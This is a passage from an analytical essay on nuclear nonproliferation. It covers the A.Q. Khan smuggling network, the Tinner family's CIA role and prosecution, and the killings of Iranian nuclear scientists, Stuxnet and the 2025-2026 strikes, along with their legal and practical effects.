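Albright and Rietz report in *Closing the Tinners’ Swiss Criminal Case* that the Tinners signed a contract with a CIA front company on 18 June 2003 and received a million dollars. Friedrich told a Swiss court that he had made the first contact and then brought in his sons. Press reports had said that Urs was working for the CIA by 2000 or 2001. Urs began work at the Malaysian factory in April 2002, so if the press reports are right, a CIA informant equipped the factory and oversaw production. Friedrich's testimony,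 if true, would mean that the agencies had another source, because they knew about the shipments three years before the contract.

Members of the network may not always have known whom they were supplying. Urs said he had assumed the centrifuges were for Pakistan until an electrician on one of his courses let slip that he lived in Libya. But Urs had reason to play down what he knew, and Tahir testified that all the suppliers knew about the Libyan customer.

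### The Malaysian factory and the BBC China

In 2001, Tahir offered an order for parts to SCOPE, a Malaysian engineering company with about 30 permanent staff, and said they were for the oil and gas industry. SCOPE bought 300 tonnes of aluminium, which needed no special licence, and cut it into fourteen kinds of part. It sent them to Dubai in four shipments between December 2002 and August 2003, for about 13 million ringgit, or $3.4 million.

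Urs Tinner took back his drawings whenever a part was finished, saying he was protecting trade secrets. When he left in October 2003, he took his computer's hard disk and his personnel file. The Malaysian police thought he was covering his tracks. The journalist Ron Suskind, cited in Arms Control Wonk (2006), wrote instead that the CIA had coordinated Tinner's departure with the seizure of a ship.

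The ship was the *BBC China*, a German-owned freighter carrying the parts from Dubai to Libya. In early October 2003, authorities searched it in the Italian port of Taranto and removed five containers. The containers held about 25,000 aluminium parts, including 2,208 centrifuge casings, in wooden boxes with SCOPE's logo.

Switzerland's federal criminal court, the Bundesstrafgericht, found in its *Urteil vom 25. September 2012* (2012) that the search missed part of the network's cargo, which reached Libya on the same ship. Tahir said that he sent electrical equipment to Libya two weeks later and that nobody stopped it either. The Malaysian police found this suspicious, perhaps because they were defending a Malaysian company, but an ordinary oversight is at least as likely.

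The CIA and Britain's MI6 took what they knew about Tahir and SCOPE to the Malaysian police on 10 November. On 19 December, Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes. It let American and British teams remove its centrifuges, its uranium hexafluoride and the weapon documents.

Urs Tinner oversimplified when he said on Swiss television in 2009 that his information had forced Libya to give up its weapons (Barker, 2009). Libyan representatives had been meeting American and British officials in secret for months before the seizure, and The Washington Times (2004) quotes a senior Pentagon official who credited President Bush's warnings to hostile governments. Libya also wanted an end to sanctions, and its centrifuge programme was going badly. The American commission called the seizure a critical factor, which seems right, because Libya could no longer deny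 the programme while it bargained over it.

### What the material accounts could show

Material accountancy could detect almost nothing that Khan sold, because drawings, pumps and training courses contain no uranium for inspectors to measure. His customers were also buying the means to make their own fissile material rather than trying to steal it from a guarded store.

The exception was uranium hexafluoride, the compound that centrifuges enrich as a gas. Libya had imported 2,263 tonnes of uranium concentrate from Niger between 1978 and 1981 but could not turn it into hexafluoride, so it bought about 2 tonnes of hexafluoride through the network. That amount contains roughly 1,350 kg of uranium, of which about 10 kg would be uranium-235 at the natural proportion. The IAEA's significant quantity for uranium at low enrichment is 75 kg of uranium-235. Libya had also discussed buying 20 tonnes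 of hexafluoride, which would have contained about 97 kg of uranium-235.

Libya was obliged to report even the 2 tonnes, and it didn't. Inspectors could not have found the unreported uranium through the supplier's accounts either. Tahir said Khan had told him the uranium came by air from Pakistan, which never joined the NPT and keeps most of its nuclear material outside safeguards. US Energy Department analysts concluded in 2005 that it came from North Korea, where inspectors at the time could watch only a few plutonium facilities. The IAEA compared the impurities in the material with its records and found no match.

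Regular inspections in Libya also missed work at a declared site. Between 1984 and 1990, Libyan scientists secretly irradiated several dozen small uranium samples in the research reactor at Tajura and separated a little plutonium. The amounts were too small to be a threat in themselves, but inspectors learned of the work only after Libya's announcement.

Once inspectors had access, their measurements were more useful. The inspectors found particles of highly enriched uranium on Libyan centrifuge equipment, which might have meant that Libya had enriched uranium. In 2005 Pakistan gave them some of its own centrifuge parts for comparison, and the results supported Libya's explanation that the equipment had arrived contaminated. But Libya's first timeline left out its dealings with Khan before 1995. Members of the network told the agency about these dealings in 2007. Their account moved the start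 of the relationship back by about a decade, according to the Arms Control Association's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History*.

Export controls might have caught the parts, but the network had spread the work over companies in thirteen countries. Malaysian nuclear experts studied photographs of the cargo and could not confirm what it was for. They wrote that the pieces "could easily be fitted into many industrial or home components". The Inspector General of Police concluded that nobody could understand the parts without knowing about the secret network. He had an interest in showing that SCOPE had acted innocently, but the experts' difficulty seems real. A catch-all rule would have helped only if someone had told the exporter or the licensing officials who the customer was.

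Financial checks came closer to exposing the trade. In January 2003, a bank asked Marco Tinner to explain payments he had received. He invented two orders to justify them, and the bank took no further action.

### Whether to wait or arrest

The authorities twice had to choose between watching Khan and stopping him. In 1975 they had one suspect, who lived in a country with working courts. A prosecution might have failed for lack of evidence, and they would have learned little from it about Pakistan's plans. If they followed him, they could hope to learn what Pakistan was buying and from whom.

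Once Khan had left the Netherlands for Pakistan, no Western police force could arrest him, and Pakistan had strong reasons to protect him. The CIA may have learned a good deal from following him, but this did not stop Pakistan from building the bomb or Iran from getting its first centrifuges.

Arresting Khan in 1975 might not have stopped Pakistan's weapons programme, which had already started, and he may already have passed on what he had copied. Kemp found that Pakistan was slower with a stolen design than other countries were with their own, so it is unclear how much the theft helped. The later sales depended much more on Khan himself, because the suppliers were his contacts and he had the standing in Pakistan to take equipment out of a state laboratory. The case for arresting him in 1975 is strong in hindsight, but mainly because of customers nobody could have foreseen then.

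By 2000, Khan had dozens of partners, and the agencies had better reasons to wait. Arresting Tahir would have warned the others, and the agencies did not yet know all the workshops or customers. Pakistan was unlikely to act against a national hero on the word of a foreign spy. Lord Butler's official British review reported in 2004 that the agencies had delayed shutting down the network so they could learn its full extent, and that by early 2003 they thought it dangerous to let the trade continue.

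They had some evidence that removing Khan alone would not stop the network. Musharraf removed him from his laboratory in March 2001, partly because of American pressure. The Malaysian factory opened after that, and most of the P-2 parts reached Libya even later.

Waiting allowed Libya to obtain more from the network. Its precision workshop, its weapon documents and all the uranium hexafluoride it got from the network arrived after the agencies had learned that Khan was supplying it. In *Fallout*, a history of the CIA's work against the network, Collins and Frantz argue that the agency disregarded the trade for more than 25 years and acted much too late. This is a more serious criticism than excessive patience, because it implies that for much of the time nobody was even preparing to act.

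The best argument for an earlier raid is that the agencies could seize a centrifuge later but could not be sure of recovering every copy of a drawing. If the police had raided Tahir's offices in 2000, Libya might never have received the weapon documents. But Libya might also have kept its first centrifuges and looked for another supplier, and the agencies would have had no shipload of parts to confront it with.

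Waiting from 2000 to 2003 turned out fairly well, but partly because Libya struggled to assemble what it bought. In 2001, American analysts thought Libya could have a weapon as early as 2007 if it received foreign help, so waiting was a serious risk by that estimate. The commission later found the date unrealistic and criticised analysts for assuming that a country that buys the parts can put them together. A country with better engineers could have made much more progress in those three years.

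### The prosecutions

Albright and Rietz estimate that more than fifty people had important roles in the network. Few of them spent long in prison. Gotthard Lerch, a German engineer who organised the manufacture of gas-handling equipment in South Africa, was sentenced to five and a half years in Germany but served two, including a year in Switzerland awaiting extradition. His associates Gerhard Wisser and Daniel Geiges were sentenced to up to 18 years in South Africa but served five-year conditional terms, mostly at home. Malaysia held Tahir for four years under an internal security law without charging him. SCOPE's managers were never prosecuted.

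The Swiss case nearly collapsed because the cabinet ordered officials on 14 November 2007 to destroy everything that investigators had seized from the Tinners. These were about 900,000 computer files, including plans for nuclear weapons that the cabinet said might fall into the wrong hands. The United States had pressed Switzerland to hand over the material or destroy it.

Swiss parliamentarians who oversee the intelligence services judged the destruction disproportionate. The Délégation des Commissions de gestion's *Affaire Tinner* (2009) found that the Americans had also suggested giving the weapon plans to a nuclear-armed state while still letting Swiss prosecutors consult them, but that the cabinet had never considered this. It also found no legal reason why the plans could not serve as evidence. The cabinet could surely have protected the plans without destroying the bank records too.

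In December 2008, a prosecutor came across 39 binders of copies in his office's archive, according to the Geschäftsprüfungskommissionen (2010). Officials took until May 2009 to give the investigating magistrate 24 of them. Those 24 binders and evidence from other countries gave the prosecutors enough to negotiate a plea.

In September 2012, Friedrich Tinner and his sons Urs and Marco admitted having helped a nuclear weapons programme. Switzerland's Federal Criminal Court approved sentences of 50 months for Urs, 41 months for Marco and a suspended 24 months for Friedrich, though the judges thought these too short. The sons did not return to prison because they had already spent that long in custody, 1,536 days for Urs and 1,237 for Marco, according to the Southeast Missourian's *Court finds 3 Swiss guilty of aiding nuclear ring*.

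The court refused to treat the family's work with the CIA as a reason to reduce the sentences. It thought they had done the work largely for money, and that working for a foreign intelligence service was itself an offence under Swiss law. It also could not tell how much they had helped expose Libya's nuclear programme, because the government had destroyed the files documenting this. A swift public trial would have required the CIA to reveal some of its methods, which it was determined not to do.

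Proving what each supplier knew was also difficult. At another hearing, a Swiss court acquitted an engineer who had worked with the Tinners on a centrifuge control system. He maintained that he had designed it for civilian use, Swissinfo reported.

### Khan's confession and the missing answers

On 4 February 2004, Khan confessed on Pakistani television and said he had acted without his government's approval. Musharraf pardoned him the next day and kept him under house arrest. Pakistan refused to let the IAEA or the United States question him in person, and passed on only written questions. A Pakistani court lifted most of the restrictions in 2009, and Khan died in 2021 without standing trial for the sales.

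Khan later withdrew his confession and claimed that he had followed government orders. Albright and Rietz find this unconvincing. They think he acted without authority in Iran and Libya, and went beyond what the government had allowed in North Korea. They may be right, but Tahir's statement that centrifuges and uranium left Pakistan by air suggests that some officials helped or failed to look. Investigators could not settle the question without access to Khan and the officers who guarded his laboratory.

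Nobody has publicly established how many copies of the designs remain. Urs Tinner and others had scanned many of the drawings, and the IAEA found that much of the network's most sensitive information, including parts of a weapon design, existed in electronic form. Some of the network's weapon documents were more recent than a related paper inspectors had found in Iran. Albright and Rietz suspected in 2012 that the Tinners still had copies, and urged the American and Swiss governments to keep watching them.

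## Killing scientists and sabotage in Iran

Western governments broke up A.Q. Khan's network with informants, a seized ship and a few prosecutions. They could not prosecute the weapons scientists of Iran, his first customer, because those scientists worked for their own government in their own country. From 2010, attackers killed some of them instead, and saboteurs damaged the plants where Iran enriched its uranium. The public evidence of who was responsible varies a good deal:

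| Date | Attack | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Death of the physicist Ardeshir Hosseinpour | Alleged: press reports blamed Israel, Iranian officials an accident |
| 2009–10 | Stuxnet, a computer worm, at Natanz | Attributed to the United States and Israel |
| 2010–12 | Killing of four scientists | Attributed to Israel |
| November 2020 | Killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh | Attributed to Israel |
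| 2020–21 | Explosions and power failure at Natanz | Attributed to Israel |
| June 2025 | Killing of at least 11 scientists | Admitted by Israel |
| February–April 2026 | Killing of more scientists, total uncertain | Partly admitted by Israel |

### The first killings

A bomb killed Masoud Alimohammadi, a physics professor, outside his home in Tehran in January 2010. That November, two attacks on the same morning killed Majid Shahriari and wounded Fereydoun Abbasi-Davani, both nuclear physicists. Gunmen shot Darioush Rezaeinejad, an electrical engineer, in July 2011. In January 2012, a bomb killed Mostafa Ahmadi Roshan, a manager at the Natanz enrichment plant.

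Newspapers suspected Israel but had little proof. Physics Today's *Three national newspapers spotlight killings of Iranian nuclear scientists* notes that The Washington Post referred only to "speculation" about Israel's role. The United States denied any part in the killings. In 2012, Iran hanged one man for Alimohammadi's murder. It also broadcast the confessions of several other people, including Maziar Ebrahimi, who later said that interrogators had tortured him into confessing.

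At least some of the victims had worked on weapons. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Covert war against Iran's nuclear scientists*, Alimohammadi feared an attack because of his secret work, though few people besides his wife knew he was more than a lecturer. The archive that Israel took from Tehran in 2018 contains minutes of 2003 meetings where he and Shahriari discussed how to hide parts of Iran's weapons project and keep the rest going. The Institute for Science and International Security's *Significance of the Targeted Nuclear Scientists in the 12-Day War* quotes Alimohammadi as saying that neutron research had to be concealed because "we have no explanation" for it.

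Even the number of dead is uncertain. The Institute counts six scientists killed before June 2025. In Georgia Tech's *Nuclear Scientists Have Long Been Targets in Covert Ops*, Jenna Jordan and Rachel Whitlark, political scientists who have studied such attacks dating back to 1944, count ten since 2007. Their higher figure presumably includes some deaths that are more doubtful, or people less closely connected to the programme.

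### Stuxnet

Stuxnet made centrifuges at Natanz spin at damaging speeds while the operators' screens showed normal readings. Security researchers discovered it in June 2010. That November, Iran's president, Mahmoud Ahmadinejad, acknowledged that software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges. The New York Times reported in 2012 that the United States and Israel had developed Stuxnet together, but neither government has formally admitted it.

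Stuxnet's effect is easier to measure than that of a killing, because IAEA inspectors were counting Iran's centrifuges. The number enriching uranium at Natanz fell from about 4,900 in May 2009 to about 3,800 in January 2010. The Institute for Science and International Security estimated at the time that Iran had replaced about 1,000 centrifuges, roughly a ninth of those it had installed. Stuxnet probably caused much of this, but Iran's early centrifuges also often broke without sabotage.

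Stuxnet's damage did not last. Iran kept up its output of low-enriched uranium, and by late 2013 it had installed about 19,000 centrifuges at two plants. Ivanka Barzashka, a researcher at King's College London, argued that year that Stuxnet might even have helped Iran by alerting its engineers to weaknesses they could fix. She may overstate the benefit, since engineers replacing broken machines can't spend that time installing new ones. Still, the worm seems to have delayed Iran by months at most.

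### Fakhrizadeh and the move to 60 percent

On 27 November 2020, attackers killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the physicist who had led Iran's weapons work and whom inspectors had never been able to interview. Iran blamed Israel, which did not confirm involvement.

Within days, Iran's parliament passed a law that ordered enrichment to 20 percent and threatened to restrict inspections unless other countries eased sanctions. Iran began enriching to 20 percent in January 2021. In February, it stopped applying the additional protocol, which had given inspectors wider access. In April, after sabotage cut the power at Natanz, Iran announced it would enrich to 60 percent. The 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 percent that inspectors can no longer verify comes from that decision.

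The attacks were not the only reason. The United States had left the 2015 nuclear deal in 2018 and reimposed sanctions, and Iran had been breaking the deal's limits since 2019. Members of parliament had drafted the law before Fakhrizadeh was killed, but his death helped them pass it. Iran also presented enriching to 60 percent as an answer to the sabotage. After the attacks, Iran had more highly enriched uranium and allowed less inspection, whatever the effect on its expertise and equipment.

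### The killings of June 2025

Israel called its plan to kill Iran's leading nuclear scientists Operation Narnia. According to Mekhennet, Strobel and colleagues (2026), in *Killing the 'brain trust'*, Israeli analysts listed the 100 most important scientists and narrowed the list to about a dozen targets. They drew on decades of espionage to compile a dossier on each man's work, home and movements. An Israeli commander said in Frontline's *Strike on Iran* (2026) that this intelligence was precise enough to direct a strike at a particular apartment in Tehran.

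Israel's investigation was targeted and very thorough. It began with a small part of one profession, and the people it covered had no say in it and could not dispute what was in their dossiers. Israel collected information on all 100 people, including the majority who survived.

The attacks began before dawn on 13 June, in the opening minutes of a twelve-day war. The next day, the Israel Defense Forces (IDF, 2025) announced that they had killed nine senior scientists and experts. They later expanded their list to 11, including Abbasi-Davani, who had survived the 2010 attack, and Mohammad Mehdi Tehranchi, a theoretical physicist who ran a large university.

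Other totals are higher because they include people who are not on Israel's list. Joshua Zarka, Israel's ambassador to France, told the Associated Press that the attacks had killed at least 14 scientists. The Institute for Science and International Security reached 19 by adding eight names from Iranian media to Israel's 11, but could not link any of the eight to Iran's old weapons programme or its successor. One was a nuclear scientist who had done some work relevant to centrifuge plants and to computer codes for nuclear weapons. Another was an antenna specialist, and a third worked on artificial intelligence and may have died only because a nearby building exploded. A fourth, who had a doctorate in chemical engineering, was the wife of a man on Israel's list. The eight also include an Ali Bekai Karimi, who may be the same person as Ali Bakouei Ketrimi on Israel's list, because the names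 are so similar.

The best-supported count of people Israel meant to kill is therefore 11, though Israel may have had other targets it did not name. The figure of 19 is closer to a count of scientists and engineers who died in the war.

Many other people died with them. Mekhennet and colleagues report that The Washington Post and the investigative group Bellingcat verified 71 civilian casualties in five of the strikes. Most of the 71 were probably deaths, since the verification relied partly on death notices, cemetery records and funeral coverage. Ten civilians, including a two-month-old baby, died in the building where Tehranchi lived. Iraj Rasooli, a microbiologist who lived three floors below him, told Frontline that he had lost his daughter, son-in-law and grandson there. Rasooli had known Tehranchi as a physicist and university head.

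Another strike on the first night missed Mohammad Reza Sedighi Saber, an explosives specialist, and killed his 17-year-old son. Israel killed Sedighi Saber on the last day of the war at a relative's home in northern Iran, where he had gone to mourn the boy. The Post verified the deaths of 15 civilians in that attack, including four minors. Airwars, which records civilian harm in wars, cites a local official's lower toll of nine dead and 33 injured.

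Israeli officers said they had done everything possible to limit harm to civilians. The human rights group HRANA counted 1,190 people killed in Iran over the whole war, according to Iran International's *Israeli attacks killed 1,190 Iranians and injured nearly 4,500*. Iranian missiles killed 31 people in Israel.

### The war of 2026

Israel and the United States attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. The first strikes killed Hossein Jabal Amelian, a brigadier general who headed the Organization of Defensive Innovation and Research (SPND, from its Persian initials). Fakhrizadeh had founded SPND, a Defence Ministry body that Western governments regard as the successor to Iran's old weapons programme. Salem and Shalev report in *Before winding down the war, US and Israel are determined to wipe* that a strike about a month later killed nine people, including Ali Fouladvand, SPND's head of research.

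Independent counts of the scientists killed in this war are hard to find. News On AIR's *Israeli attacks killed top Iranian nuclear scientists* (2026) reported that Benjamin Netanyahu, Israel's prime minister, said on 12 March that Israel had killed top nuclear scientists. He later claimed two more. Published lists can be misleading. Defense Mirror's *Israel Killed Two Iranian Nuclear Scientists in Past Days* (2026) includes Sedighi Saber and Abbasi-Davani among those killed "in recent months", although both had died the previous June.

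The range of targets had widened, and Salem and Shalev report that Israel seemed to be killing even low-level figures. One of the dead was Mohammad Reza Kia, who was buried as a martyr in late March in his home town in the mountains north of Tehran. Almost nothing is publicly known about his work except that he had written a few papers and been a doctoral student in nuclear engineering from 2010 to 2017. An Israeli security source told the reporters that the targets included libraries, laboratories, the people who worked in them, and those who might replace them.

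Under a definition this broad, a government can treat a student as a threat because of a job he might later take. The government might have had better evidence against Kia than it has released, but outsiders cannot check.

### What Iran lost

The Institute for Science and International Security makes the fullest case that the killings of 2025 worked. All 11 men on Israel's list had worked at SPND or had ties to it, and nine had taken part in the Amad Plan, Iran's organised weapons programme of the early 2000s. Six were experts in explosives or in setting them off at several points at once, which an implosion bomb requires. Four understood neutron initiators, the devices that start the chain reaction, and four could measure whether a component had worked in a test. At least three wrote or used computer simulations of nuclear explosions.

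The scientists killed were 60 years old on average. They had learned much of their work by doing it, and younger colleagues who had only read the reports would lack some of their tacit knowledge. The Institute argues that perhaps only a few people in a secret programme know how all the parts fit together. Israel also destroyed a copy of the programme's records in Tehran, so the survivors may have fewer documents to learn from.

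The argument also concerns people who have not yet joined. During the June war, Israel warned a much larger group of scientists over social media that they would die if they worked on nuclear weapons, and it offered rewards to informants. A young engineer considering such work would have to worry about his family as well as himself, and about whether a colleague was reporting on him.

Mohammad Eslami, who runs Iran's atomic energy organisation, told Frontline that the killings had had "zero impact" and that the dead were university lecturers who did not work for him. He would probably have said this whether or not it was true, and the alleged weapons work was in a different organisation. The president of Shahid Beheshti University, where five of the murdered men had taught, was more candid, saying the loss had created a gap that would take time to fill.

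There are better reasons to doubt that the loss of these scientists was decisive. Minutes from 2003 show the project's leaders planning for its survival. Tehranchi called for records of everything they had done, and Alimohammadi said they must not lose good staff. Tehranchi and Abbasi-Davani then spent two decades at universities, where each supervised many graduate students. They had presumably passed some of their generation's experience to a younger one before Israel killed the two men.

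The survivors have also continued to work. Ynet's *‘Dead men walking’*, citing The Telegraph, reports that within two months of the war Israeli experts believed new scientists had already replaced those killed. Iran had moved some of them into hiding. That surely slows their work, but there is little evidence that fear has kept people out of the programme. Nobody has been able to survey Iranian weapons scientists as Ball and Gerber surveyed Russians.

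Abbasi-Davani's career suggests that intimidation has limits. He became head of Iran's atomic energy organisation in 2011, the year after the attempt on his life. He later sat in parliament, and before his death he said on television that he would work on nuclear weapons if asked.

### Estimates of the delay

Before June 2025, American intelligence agencies thought Iran could build a bomb in about three to six months. After the June attacks, they raised their estimate to nine months to a year. They had not changed it by May 2026, after two months of a second war in which Israel killed more scientists, according to *US intelligence indicates limited new damage to Iran's nuclear program, sources say*, a Reuters report in the Miami Herald.

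By this estimate, everything Israel and the United States did in June 2025 gained them about three to nine months. The killings can account for only part of that, because the same attacks wrecked three enrichment plants. The estimate is hard to reconcile with Zarka's claim, published in Dawn, that the loss of the scientists alone had set Iran back by "quite a number of years".

The Institute for Science and International Security is much more optimistic. In May 2026, it judged that Iran had a low chance of completing a weapon even over one or two years, partly because Iran had lost personnel. According to *US, Israel Cripple Iran’s Nuclear Weaponization Work, New Report Shows* (Vilches Arguello, 2026), the institute thought the American estimate was inconsistent with the visible destruction.

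Part of the disagreement may be about what kind of bomb Iran would build. From 2023, the CIA gathered intelligence that SPND researchers were exploring a crude device. Iran could have made it in about six months, but could not have tested it beforehand or put it on a missile. Such a bomb requires much less of the 11 men's knowledge. Nicole Grajewski, a specialist on Iran's nuclear programme at Sciences Po in Paris, told Salem and Shalev that Iran still had enough uranium and expertise for a simple gun-type bomb, which fires one piece of uranium into another, and could in theory make a rapid effort to build one within one to two years. A compact, reliable missile warhead is harder to build, and the killings probably set that work back more.

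David Albright, who heads the Institute, told Reuters that the killings had made it much less certain that an Iranian bomb would work as intended. This could be true even if the American timetable is right. But a government that feared a bomb would be unwise to rely on it failing.

### Nearly 100 earlier cases

Attacks on nuclear scientists go back to the Second World War. In December 1944, the United States sent Moe Berg, a former baseball player turned spy, to a lecture in Zurich by the German physicist Werner Heisenberg. Berg carried a pistol and had authority to shoot Heisenberg if he concluded that Germany was close to a bomb, but he decided that it wasn't.

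Jordan and Whitlark have collected nearly 100 cases from 1944 to 2025 in which governments captured, threatened, injured or killed scientists to stop an adversary from acquiring weapons of mass destruction. At least four countries carried out such attacks, against people working for nine national nuclear programmes. Since 1950, the most frequent targets have been people working for Egypt, Iraq and Iran. In Georgia Tech's article, Jordan and Whitlark conclude that removing experts may delay a programme but is unlikely to end it, and may make a government want the bomb more.

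In June 1980, Yahya al-Mashad, an Egyptian physicist who worked for Iraq's nuclear programme, was killed in a Paris hotel, and many accounts blame Israel. The same year, Israel's intelligence service, the Mossad, allegedly bombed the home of Mario Fiorelli, an Italian engineer whose firm supplied Iraq. Israel bombed Iraq's reactor in 1981, and Iraq responded by building the secret enrichment industry that inspectors discovered ten years later. The campaign may have delayed Iraq's programme and made Fiorelli's colleagues more cautious, but the programme that followed was larger and better hidden.

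Jordan and Whitlark's conclusion is plausible, but their article presents it without statistics, and the cases are hard to compare. They range from kidnapping, which removes a scientist from his government's programme and may lead him to help his captors, to threats, which may only lead him to hire a bodyguard. Governments also attack scientists in the programmes that frighten them most, which tend to be large and pursued with determination. Such programmes would probably continue even if a few of their staff were killed, which would make killing look less effective than it is. But a programme that stops after an assassination may have stopped for other reasons.

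William Tobey, a former American nonproliferation official, wrote in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists in 2012 that he thought killing nuclear scientists was unlikely to stop a programme, even if it slowed one down. By then Iran had been training nuclear specialists for decades, and a large, established programme can replace a few people more easily than a new one can.

### Separating the killings from everything else

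Iran has not built a bomb, but that doesn't show that the killings worked, because its government had already decided not to build one. American intelligence and the IAEA concluded that Iran had halted its organised weapons programme in 2003, more than six years before Alimohammadi's death. The supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, then maintained a religious ruling against nuclear weapons. Israel and some experts contend that Iran secretly preserved important parts of the work, but neither the CIA nor the Mossad believed in 2025 that Iran had begun to build a bomb.

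The killings paused after 2012, having removed no centrifuges or uranium. Under a 2015 agreement, Iran removed about two-thirds of its centrifuges and nearly all its low-enriched uranium in return for relief from sanctions, and inspectors could verify both. Some people credit the pressure of sabotage and assassination for persuading Iran to negotiate, while others credit sanctions or a new president, and there is no good way to divide the credit.

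In 2025 and 2026, Israel attacked both Iran's nuclear scientists and its facilities. Frontline reports that strikes also destroyed the plant at Isfahan where Iran would have turned enriched uranium into metal, a necessary step towards a bomb. According to The Jerusalem Post, Israel attacked weapons development sites more than enrichment plants in the 2026 war, including an underground complex where Israel said scientists were making nuclear components. If work at such a site stops, the cause may be the loss of people, the loss of equipment, or an order to wait until the bombing ends.

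### Whether scientists are lawful targets

Israel's legal case is stronger for the killings of 2025 and 2026 than for the earlier ones. Outside an armed conflict, human rights law allows a state to kill someone only as a last resort against an immediate threat to life, which a professor driving to work does not pose. The killings of 2010–12 and 2020 could therefore be lawful only if Israel and Iran were already in an armed conflict, and it is doubtful that they were.

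In a war, armies may legally attack enemy soldiers at almost any time, and some of the dead were soldiers, including Jabal Amelian, a general. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities. Under guidance the International Committee of the Red Cross published in 2009, weapons research and production are generally too remote from the fighting to count as direct participation. But some of the experts consulted for the guidance had doubts about extreme cases, such as nuclear weapons experts in the Second World War.

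Israel relies on something like that exception. Its armed forces said that all the scientists killed in the opening attack were "key factors in the development of Iranian nuclear weapons", a statement quoted in the Lieber Institute's *Attacking Scientists and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2025). The main objection is that Iran may not have been developing a nuclear weapon. Rafael Grossi, the head of the IAEA, told Frontline that his inspectors had found no credible information that it was. If nobody was building a bomb, the comparison with wartime Los Alamos is weak, and the men were closer to experts who might have built one later.

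Even when a scientist is a lawful target, an attack on him is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. Uncertainty about how well such killings work therefore matters legally as well as practically. Killing ten neighbours to delay a nuclear bomb by several years is a different decision from killing them to delay it by a few weeks, though many people would reject both.

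The moral argument for killing weapons scientists is that people who knowingly help a hostile government build a nuclear bomb share responsibility for the harm its use would cause, and they could choose other work. Killing a dozen of them might also save many lives if it avoided a war. This is a serious argument, but it applied better in 2012 than in 2025, when the killings accompanied a war instead of replacing one.

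Critics of the killings object that the victims had no trial and that the evidence against them remained mostly secret. Much of the relevant research also has ordinary uses. Tehranchi's brother said Tehranchi had worked on electromagnetics, though documents and photographs from the archive place him at weapons tests. Iran's critics can reasonably reply that no court could have tried him. The objection is stronger in Kia's case, because nobody has published comparable evidence about him.

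The argument also applies to Israeli scientists. Israel is widely believed to have nuclear weapons, and Iran could say that the people who make them share responsibility for a threat to Iranian cities. Few defenders of Israel's policy would accept that Iran may therefore kill those scientists at home.

### Retaliation

Iran apparently tried to fight back in kind in February 2012, a month after Ahmadi Roshan's death, but largely failed, according to The Christian Science Monitor. A bomb wounded the wife of an Israeli diplomat in New Delhi, police in Georgia found another on an Israeli embassy car, and bombs went off in a house in Bangkok that a group of Iranians had rented. Iran denied involvement.

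On 15 June 2025, two days after Israel began killing scientists, Iranian missiles hit the Weizmann Institute of Science in Rehovot and destroyed laboratories. Nobody died there, but researchers lost years of work. Many Israelis saw the attack as revenge for the killings. In October 2024, Israel had announced the arrest of seven East Jerusalem residents whom it accused of plotting for Iran to kill an Israeli scientist. In September 2026, a plot against an Israeli scientist led to convictions.

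In August 2025, Iran hanged one of its own nuclear scientists, Roozbeh Vadi, after accusing him of passing Israel information that helped it kill his colleagues. Outsiders can't judge whether he was guilty, and Ebrahimi's case is a reason for caution. A scientist who fears such an accusation may avoid all foreigners, including inspectors.

### The effect on inspectors

Inspectors have lost monitoring access because of attacks in which they had no part. After an attack in June 2021 on a workshop in Karaj that made centrifuge parts, Iran removed the IAEA's cameras and suggested that the saboteurs might have used them. Rafael Grossi, the agency's director general, called the idea absurd, but Iran did not let the agency install new cameras for several months. Iran was already accusing the agency of leaking the names of Iranian scientists.

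Sanctions lists raise a similar difficulty. The UN put Abbasi-Davani on its list in 2007, and the United States sanctioned Sedighi Saber in May 2025, a month before his death. Israel had far better information than these lists contain, and there is no evidence that it chose its targets from them. But a scientist who sees his name on one may now fear assassination as well as financial penalties, and his government has another reason not to name its staff to anyone.

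The killings also removed witnesses. In 2011, Iran told the IAEA that Asghar Hashemitabar, a specialist in explosives measurement, worked in its nuclear programme but that inspectors could not question him. Israel killed him in June 2025. He and Fakhrizadeh would probably have said little while their government was watching. But if Iran decides to give a full account, inspectors will need people like them, as they did in South Africa.

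After the June war, Iran refused to admit Grossi, and its parliament considered leaving the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Iran was reportedly considering withdrawal again in March 2026, according to the Stimson Center's *Nuclear Security News and Member Updates Roundup, March 2026* (2026), but had not left by the end of November. The bombing of its plants mattered more to this dispute than the killings did, though Iranian officials complain of both.

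Another risk is that scientists will sell their expertise to other states or to private groups. Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association warned in 2026 that some might do so if the Iranian government collapsed, WWBL reported. Western governments had the same fear about Soviet scientists in the 1990s and paid them to stay at home. It would be much harder to make such an offer to people whose colleagues had just died in Israeli and American attacks.

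### Outside the treaty

The Non-Proliferation Treaty does not authorise the killings, the IAEA did not ask for them, and Israel has never joined the treaty. But Israel shared the treaty's aim of keeping Iran from acquiring nuclear weapons, and some of its intelligence, notably the Iranian nuclear archive it took in 2018, had also helped IAEA inspectors.

According to To Vima's *Inside ‘Operation Narnia,’ the Daring Attack Israel Feared It Couldn’t Pull Off*, Israel feared that it had already lost the fight to limit Iran's enrichment, so it decided to kill the scientists who could turn the uranium into a bomb. Controlling fissile material was no longer effective, and Israel tried to limit expertise instead. Expertise was much harder to control, because scientists can train successors and inspectors can't weigh knowledge as they try to weigh uranium.

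American officials, too, seem to have thought the uranium mattered most. Reuters reported in May that they had recently considered ground raids on the tunnels at Isfahan to remove it. The Arms Control Association's *The U.S. War on Iran* (2026) had predicted in March that Iran would come out of the war with its nuclear expertise and probably its key materials.

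## Monitoring a small profession compared with monitoring everyone

The Israeli analysts who planned Operation Narnia began with 100 scientists in a country of about 90 million people. The American Personnel Reliability Program covered almost 120,000 people in 1975, or about one American in 1,800. Most monitoring in the nuclear regime covered a similarly small share of the population. Monitoring a whole population differs in more than size, and the other differences affect both whether it is fair and whether it works.

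### Consent, law and cost

An American missile officer consents to her vetting and can ask for other work if she finds it intolerable. Filling in a 2004 FBI form for people who wanted to work with dangerous pathogens was likewise voluntary, although anyone who left out the information might not get access. If everyone were monitored, people could not avoid it by changing jobs.

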